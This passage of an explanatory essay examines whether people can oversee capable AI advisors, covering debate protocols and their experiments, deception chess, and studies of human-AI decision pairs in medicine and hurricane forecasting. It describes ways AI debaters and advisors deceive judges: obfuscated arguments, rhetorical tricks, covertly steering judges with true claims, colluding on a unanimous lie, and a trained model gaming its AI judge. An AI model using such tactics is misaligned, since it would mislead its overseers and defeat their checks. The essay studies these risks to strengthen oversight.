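Christiano also points out a serious defect. Suppose the friendly advisor runs a program with an excellent record of choosing treatments. The judge can ignore the medicine and work out which advisor ran the program. If the two disagree about its output, they can divide the calculation in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single step that she can check. She wins the game, but only by trusting the program, so she will follow it even if it has a hidden flaw. He suggests some repairs,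 such as telling the judge nothing about how well different programs have performed, but finds none of them very satisfactory.

The adversarial advisor also has to be good enough to provide a meaningful test. A team could build an unusually eloquent friendly advisor and instruct the judge to believe whichever advisor is more eloquent. The friendly advisor would then beat any less eloquent opponent, but this would prove nothing unless correct answers have more eloquent explanations. Christiano therefore wants critics to have the same expertise as the team whose advisor they are trying to defeat.

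### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related game in which neither AI system has the job of misleading anyone:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
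5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems. Once a system has learned to win debates, its users can ask a question and take its opening answer without hearing the arguments. A minister could also hold a debate whenever she faces a hard decision. Wyeth and Demski rejected debate, and their own plan uses a single advisor.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights, because the debate follows only the line of argument that the two sides think matters most. If both are very good debaters, the result of that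 line is evidence about how all the others would have gone.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues compare debate with three classes of problem from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. NP contains problems, such as large sudokus, whose solutions a computer can check in a reasonable time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited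 number of turns.

A judge who can work only for a reasonable time can solve problems in P by herself. If a single advisor gives her solutions to check, she can also solve problems in NP. If she hears a long enough debate between two perfect debaters, she can solve any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists think is much larger than NP.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If the first total is wrong, either the two half totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

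The judge may not even need to read most of what the debaters write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have Alice write out every step of a calculation and Bob point to one that is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* basic operations, she reads at most

$$\log_2(s)+3$$

bits, which is 23 for about a million operations. The proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can find any error that exists.

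It also assumes that the judge always gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy and worry that people may reject any argument against something they already believe.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate usefully, so the researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Two AI debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing three pixels each, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels in total, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

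The liar had to name its digit in advance. When any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent. More importantly, the liar could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake one. An advisor arguing about an epidemic can cite a trial that never took place, and the minister may have no quick way to check.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

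A long argument can contain an error that nobody can find, even if every fact in it is easy to check. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose one debater gives the minister a 1,000-step argument that a vaccine is safe for newborns. His opponent knows from separate evidence that it isn't, so at least one step must be wrong, but every step looks plausible. If exactly one is wrong and the opponent challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise the challenge fails and the minister concludes that the argument is sound. She could distrust all long arguments, but then honest debaters would lose whenever they needed a long argument to show the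 truth. This is a serious problem for the assumption that lies are easy to refute, because the opponent knows that the conclusion is false and still can't refute the argument for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into parts, and the second, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give many parts a low probability, and she loses because she can't show where he is wrong.

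An honest Alice can also lose if her argument isn't "stable", meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of its parts would change its conclusion. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that covers the same kinds of problem. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob either picks one part to debate further or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

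For example, suppose the minister will accept that closing schools slows the virus if most of 99 published studies support it. Alice says 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 studies support the claim, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a 26 per cent chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she had said 50, she might be wrong about only one of them, and his chance would be 2 per cent. Under the rules, Bob can object that the claim of 50 studies is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if she is right.

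Each study may rest on further claims, which makes errors harder to catch. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false part at each of five levels, he reaches the error in only 1 of 1,024 debates. It would take about 3,000 debates to catch Alice 95 per cent of the time. That is far less work than checking all of the roughly 9.5 billion claims produced by dividing each claim into 99 parts five times.

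Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no method can do much better if it uses human judgement only to answer individual questions. The minister would still lose some true conclusions, since the evidence for many policies is close to evenly balanced. In those cases, the debaters may be more useful if they say so. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified.

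### How well people judge debates

Experiments on debate before 2025 had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

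Two newer studies asked people for their judgments before and after they heard AI systems argue. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life, with 507 people in total, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Both teams compared debate with a single advisor that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

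| Percentage of judgements that were correct | Before debate | After debate | Before single advisor | After single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

The single advisor did the most harm when it argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges kept the right answer in only 49 per cent of those cases. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9 per cent of all sessions with a single advisor ended with the judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. An opponent gives people some protection against a misleading advisor. Among sceptical judges, however, the difference in final accuracy between debate and a single advisor was small enough to be due to chance.

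People were also often wrong after hearing a debate. Carro and colleagues gave judges two options, so guessing would be right half the time, and judges who heard debates were right only 57.6 per cent of the time. When groups of judges heard debates and took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A minister might therefore do better with a panel of judges, but a panel that is wrong about a third of the time is still a weak safeguard against a dangerous plan.

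Debaters can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters could use only facts from the story. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early idea meant to influence how people judged the rest. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

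The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The average is 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)* reports the opposite bias in AI judges, who favoured the second speaker. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both sides write at the same time, then swapping the order in which their arguments appeared.

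Liu and colleagues chose difficult cases, in which the innocent suspect was the one readers of the story most often blamed, and kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The same tricks might have less effect in an ordinary debate. But the researchers told the debaters which tricks to use, and a system trained on thousands of human verdicts might discover more effective ones.

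Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who did not. This may mean judges should concentrate on evidence, or careful judges may just be more likely to notice it. Nobody told judges what to concentrate on, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### AI systems as judges

Training a system through debate takes far more verdicts than people can provide, so developers may use a weaker AI model as the judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

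*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved.

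On problems like these, almost all the benefit came from one independent criticism, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The minister might get much of the value of a debate by asking a second advisor what is wrong with the first one's plan, as long as she then checks the answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training. An AI model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker AI judge accepted them. It eventually learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject solutions. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

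In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict what it can do. Restrictions also have a drawback, since some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

### Steering the judge with true statements

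The minister can also reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater often has several honest ways to win and can choose the one that also serves another aim.

For example, a debater might correctly argue that the minister should close the schools. It could win by citing hospital admissions, infections among teachers, or the failure of one company's air filters. If its goals included making her distrust that company, it would cite the filter failure. Its opponent might have little reason to object, because the fact is true and the verdict doesn't depend on it. This resembles reporting only the favourable trials, except that the minister still gets the right answer to her question.

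Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a debater can make small changes to its claims without hurting its chance of winning. Through these changes, it can give the judge information on an unrelated matter, and the amount can grow with each round. They propose that the opponent also check for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits the changes a debater can make undetected, but does not ensure that the judge learns only about the question being debated.

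### When all the advisors agree on a lie

Another possible failure is that the advisors never disagree. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a model in which several superintelligent advisors know which of two answers to a question is right and the human doesn't. The human chooses an answer and selects an advisor who gave it, picking at random if there are several. Each advisor mainly wants to be selected, but also has a very slight preference about whether the human ends up right or wrong.

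The advisors answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers first. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. If not, each advisor presents one piece of evidence for its own answer in every round. The human finds each piece somewhat convincing and doesn't allow for the advisors having chosen what to show her. After enough rounds, the answer with more advisors behind it wins. If the advisors are evenly split, the answer that is slightly easier to support wins.

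Suppose the truth is easier to support, but the advisors would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two advisors, the first has to tell the truth. If it lied, the second would tell the truth, win the tie and be the only advisor the human could select. The second then agrees with the first, because it would lose if it lied.

With three advisors, there are no ties. If the first tells the truth, the second can safely lie, because the third then decides which side wins and slightly prefers the lie. The first advisor foresees this and lies, and the other two repeat the lie. The human hears the same false answer from three superintelligent advisors.

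In this model, if the number of advisors is even, they tell the truth when the truth is easier to support. If the number is odd, they tell the truth when they slightly prefer the human to be right. Sornwanee concludes that the number of advisors should depend on the advisors and the problem. But if the minister knew whether her advisors wanted her to be right, she would already know much about the danger the debate was supposed to protect her from.

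The odd-even rule also assumes that the advisors predict each other perfectly, that they care only slightly whether the human succeeds, and that she can't reject a unanimous answer or check any evidence herself. These assumptions are very strong, so the rule is a poor guide to how many advisors a real minister should have. It does show that setting advisors against each other won't necessarily make them disagree, because agreeing on a lie can be the best strategy for all of them.

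### Chess with advisors of unknown loyalty

Chess offers a way to test advice from a much more capable AI, because computers already play far better than people and every game has a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle, one to help the player win and one to make her lose. A player would receive one of them at random. She would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which one she had. She would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to a move the oracle suggested.

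The researchers would mainly measure how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player should follow its advice. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40 per cent worse news than one of 20 per cent. Sometimes she should follow an oracle that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and she has no idea which, following an oracle with a 20 per cent chance of being friendly doubles her chance of winning. A probably hostile oracle is also worth following in a chess position she is almost certain to lose, so the researchers would need to exclude such positions.

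A hostile oracle couldn't keep suggesting obviously bad moves, because the player would stop listening, so it would have to steer her towards positions where a losing move looks good. A friendly oracle would have trouble too, since the best move may look strange to a human and a hostile oracle could copy anything it said to prove its loyalty. The friendly oracle might have to recommend a weaker move that she could understand. Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player. Their paper proposes these oracles, but they did not build them.

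In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reported a small version with human advisors. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and the three advisors were rated about 1500 to 1600. One advisor was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose. The opponent was the chess program Komodo 12, which Zane estimated at about 1200 to 1300. Alex and the advisors discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

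Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the deceivers was the honest advisor. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisors, and had avoided positions that looked risky. The advisors suggested many moves that Alex recognised as good but would not have thought of, which supports the idea that checking is easier than producing. The result also suggests that a person can benefit from advice without knowing whom to trust.

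However, the deceivers did little to test it. The one Alex trusted had planned to give good advice first and betray Alex later, but Komodo played so badly that the deceiver never got the chance. At one point, the honest advisor recommended a queen move, and this deceiver made up a worry that the queen would get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the queen would have been trapped, so the lie may have saved Alex from losing the game.

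In a second game, the player lost. The player, who was new to chess, faced the weaker program Komodo 10 with advice from one honest and two deceptive advisors, all rated around 1900. On move 22, one of the deceivers suggested capturing a rook. The honest advisor warned that this was a terrible mistake, but time was short and the player took the rook, lost a queen on the next move, and was checkmated on move 34. The honest advisor had struggled to explain anything more than a move or two ahead, and the deceivers could easily invoke general principles too.

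The second result may mean that good and bad advice become harder to tell apart as the gap in skill grows. But the player was also confused about chess notation and believed there was only one liar, and either could have contributed to the loss. Zane never organised a third game, so there is no way to separate these causes.

Two games are too few to show much about superintelligence. The advisors were amateur players who could see only somewhat further ahead than the people they advised, and they had not tried to deceive anyone at chess before. A superintelligent advisor could probably plan a deception much further ahead, and would be less likely to accidentally help the person it was deceiving. *Deception Chess* also raises the worry that an AI system would have many more chances to deceive people than the advisors had in one game, and might need to succeed only once.

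## How well people decide with AI advice

The deceivers in those chess games were trying to make the player lose. Most AI advice comes from systems meant to help, but the person still has to decide when to follow it. If people often reject good advice and accept bad advice from a helpful system, the third premise is in doubt even without deception.

### Two standards for the pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which a person advised by an AI does better than the person alone, from human-AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation gives the minister a reason to ask for advice, but if there is augmentation without synergy, she would get more accurate results by letting the AI decide.

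Suppose her officials have to predict which of 100 districts will run out of hospital beds this month. An official working alone gets 75 right, and the AI advisor gets 90 right. Two officials, Ana and Ben, each see all the advice and make the final call:

| | Good advice overruled (out of 90) | Bad advice overruled (out of 10) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 4 | 79 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 93 |

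Ana does better than she would alone, but worse than the advisor. She corrects four of its mistakes and adds 15 of her own. If she had approved everything without reading it, she would have scored 90.

For yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the advisor's accuracy, *g* the share of its good advice that the official overrules, and *b* the share of its bad advice that she overrules. Then

$$\text{pair's accuracy}=a(1-g)+(1-a)b$$

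and the pair beats the advisor only if

$$\frac{b}{g}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an advisor is right 90 per cent of the time, an official who can overrule it improves the results only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule bad advice as good advice. Ben is 18 times as likely, and Ana only 2.4 times. If the advisor were right 99 per cent of the time, the official would have to be more than 99 times as likely, and even Ben would make the results worse.

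However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If Ana's wrong decisions each caused a day's delay, and the four mistakes she caught would each have left a hospital without beds, the ministry may be better off with her than without her. This matters for AI safety because the main reason to keep a person in charge is to prevent rare disasters. The experiments mostly measure average performance, so they provide little evidence of how well people catch the mistakes that would cause one.

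### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the advisor design. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

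In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that is limited to generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results include a score for the AI alone.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

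On average, AI advice helped people, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it. The margins of error for the two negative figures overlap, so these figures don't show that pairs have become worse.

The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the average result for pairs was negative on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). It was slightly positive on creation tasks, such as writing a text (+0.19), but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Most of the minister's choices are closer to decision tasks, although drafting a plan for an epidemic is partly creative.

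It mattered even more who was better at the task. When the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Percentage correct | Human alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
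| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the AI has named the wrong one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

This weakens the third premise, because a minister with a very capable advisor would be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. She would still gain a lot from the advice, since people in the 2024 analysis gained more from AI when it was better than they were (+0.74 compared with working alone). But she would probably do worse than the advisor, and that gap would tempt others to take the decision away from her.

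These averages have limitations. The studies vary widely, and comparing a pair with the better of two measured scores is slightly unfair to the pair, because the better score is more likely to have benefited from luck. AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of the systems tested are probably weaker than current ones.

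### Doctors with AI

Medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI models on giving clinical second opinions, summarises three randomised trials. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In these last two trials, doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

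Such trials can miss a modest advantage. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial planned with at least 35 practising physicians in each group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. If the true difference were 5 points, a trial of that size would miss it about six times in seven. Doctors may therefore add a little to what the AI can do alone, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they add much.

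Doctors may also follow the AI when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each worked through 16 dermatology questions with a model's answers and sources. The invitation did not mention that some of the answers or citations were incorrect. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. It answered about 86 per cent of the eligible questions correctly. If the questions were yes-or-no, a physician would have to be more than six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than a model that accurate.

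Explaining an AI's advice doesn't reliably keep bad advice from making people's decisions worse. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

### Human-computer chess teams

In chess, human-computer teams once beat computers playing alone. The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 a year later. In 1998 he helped start advanced chess, a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. It resembled the tournaments Vinge had suggested five years earlier. Kasparov had just beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers, but a month later he drew his first advanced chess match against him 3–3, because the computers cancelled out much of his advantage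 in calculation.

A 2005 online chess tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, one of the best chess machines of the time. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov credited their win to their method, and concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a poor process.

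The advantage did not last, though there is no agreed date for its end. In 2005 engines (chess-playing programs) still misjudged some positions in ways that a good player could recognise. As engines improved, such mistakes became rare enough that a player who overruled the engine was usually wrong. By the late 2010s few people thought a human could add much to the best engines.

Advice from a stronger player is still extremely valuable to a weaker one. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a player gains from a few secret suggestions. Two copies of the chess engine Stockfish, set to the same modest strength, played each other, and a third copy, stronger than the world champion, could replace a few of White's moves. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

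| Moves replaced | Average score, moves chosen at random | Average score, moves chosen carefully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Two | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Three | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Four | 0.57 | 0.91 |

One well-timed suggestion raised the score more than five random ones, which brought it only to about 0.59. A human player would benefit less, because people often fail to win from winning positions. Keren estimates that this lowers their score by about 0.08 on average.

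The helper chose when to step in, and White always obeyed. In one version, the helper simulated what White would probably do next and stepped in only if its own move was better by a large enough margin. An advisor to the minister could save her time the same way, by speaking up only when she was about to make a serious mistake. But it would need an accurate model of what she does when left alone, and an advisor with a hidden aim could also use that model to choose when to mislead her.

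### Hurricane forecasting in 2026

Hurricane forecasters already work with an AI advisor that often forecasts better than they do. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast every six hours, using many computer models and their own judgement. In June 2025 they began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. It learned from past weather, whereas traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

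The specialists can see the model's forecast before they finish their own, yet theirs is often less accurate. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through September 6, 2026, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. That figure probably rests mostly on Pacific storms, since the Atlantic season was unusually quiet. The first Atlantic hurricane did not form until October 7, according to WLRN's *Why Florida's quiet hurricane season was anything but ordinary* (2026).

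The comparison was closer in 2025. The center's own annual assessment, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the path forecasts from DeepMind's model were slightly better than the official ones up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and better from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model. Official forecasts of storms' strength were about as good as DeepMind's in the Atlantic in 2025, and again across the three basins in early September 2026.

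The model does improve the specialists' work. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reported that before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, the model gave them unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. They predicted that it would reach Category 5, the strongest category, when it had only just become a hurricane, which was earlier than they had ever made such a prediction.

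So the specialists gain from the advice, but they don't improve on it when predicting storms' paths. Part of the reason is that they want the official forecast to be steady as well as accurate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, and a mayor can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. The specialists therefore move the official forecast gradually, knowing that it loses some accuracy as a result. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts jumped around before settling on a path further east, while the official forecast moved steadily in that direction. The model's average error was still much lower, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

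This is a real human contribution, but it may not last. Once the specialists decide how much accuracy to give up for consistency, a fairly simple program could probably smooth the model's forecasts for them. They would still have to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a late warning, which depends on what people want.

The specialists' other contributions depend on information and experience. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the center, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). Specialists do, and they also judge which models suit a particular storm and how to blend them. Between 2023 and 2025 they predicted rapid strengthening better than the models they compared themselves with, but for most of that period they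 didn't yet have DeepMind's model. Developers could give future models more of the live data.

The specialists can't check the model's reasoning. Forecasters quoted in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong, and one said this made meteorologists uncomfortable. They trust it because of its record, and they can measure the accuracy of each forecast within days. The minister would rarely have such a record for her advisor, because a country has few epidemics and no one finds out what would have happened under a different policy.

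### Relying on advice too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice one should have accepted. Ana did both. She accepted six of the advisor's ten mistakes and overruled 15 good predictions. Measures against one often make the other worse. For example, a warning that the advisor may be wrong could lead her to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

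*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's description of its safety plans, raises the concern that people will always defer to an AI that "spoon-feeds" them an answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of having a human in the loop. Possible remedies are to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the advice, or to show them how confident the AI is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference to synergy. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations, though this may reflect other differences between the studies.

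Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several remedies on a task in which people and an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people.

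The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the people's majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, which was better than either could do alone, even though the AI was much better than the people on average.

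The approach worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people did not find the same sentences hard to the same degree. The gain was small, about 30 sentences out of 1,918, and the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on those same sentences. A minister deciding alone would also lack a majority vote.

Next, they tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations from the sources helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With this help, the combination reached 91.3 per cent, which implies that people were now right on about 85 per cent of the difficult sentences.

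This suggests giving the minister evidence before the advisor's recommendation, or instead of it, so that she would have to reach her own conclusion. But that works only if she can understand the evidence, and the advisor would still choose what to show her, as in the example of the ten trials.

The benefit also faded as people became better at the task. Evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adjusting the help. Their experiments did not test whether people lose skills by relying on AI for years.

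### Dividing the work

Besides sending only some cases to people, designers can divide the work by giving the person and the AI different parts of the same task. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this in a planned way, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better against both standards, though Vaccaro and colleagues say that only controlled experiments can show whether the division was the cause.

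Dividing the cases between the AI and a person improves accuracy, but it gives up the advisor design's safeguard that every decision goes through a person. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI had the final say on about 85 per cent of the sentences. If the ministry worked this way, the advisor would decide most cases itself and send the minister only those it was unsure about. She would never see a case where the advisor was confident but wrong, or had a reason to report high confidence.

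Dividing each task between the advisor and the decision-maker fits the design better. The advisor could forecast how many hospital admissions would follow from each policy, and the minister could decide how many prevented admissions would justify the loss of a month's schooling. Nearly all the experiments used questions with a known right answer, so they tested people on the part she would hand over. The evidence suggests that she will often be wrong if she rejects a policy because she doubts the forecast, but it gives no reason to think she is making a mistake if she accepts the forecast and objects to what the policy does to children.

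Some of the Google DeepMind researchers go further and argue that people will, by definition, always be more accurate than AI on questions about human values. If nobody would endorse an action even after careful deliberation, the action doesn't fit human values, however good the AI is at everything else. People may be bad at describing their values, so the researchers suggest that an AI could draft principles from people's answers for people to criticise.

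A critic agreed that people are the source of information about their values, but doubted that this makes them accurate. People's conclusions change with what they have read and how someone frames the question, so it isn't clear which answer is correct. The critic also argued that a committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict what it would say about a proposal. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet, and a real meeting might even be worse because someone could manipulate its members.

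The researchers replied that somebody has to check whether the predictions are accurate, which requires asking people. They added that values change, and that an AI could behave well in tests and differently in use. This is a good argument for continuing to consult people. But comparing the predictions with real answers on a random sample of decisions might be enough. If so, the minister would check the AI only occasionally, and it would make most of the decisions without her.

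## What constant good advice does to the person who takes it

If asking people is the only way to check an AI's predictions about their values, those people need values and judgement of their own. The fourth premise is that the minister's values and judgement will survive years of advice. Consulting her advisor every day could change her even if every piece of advice were good.

### The Whispering Earring

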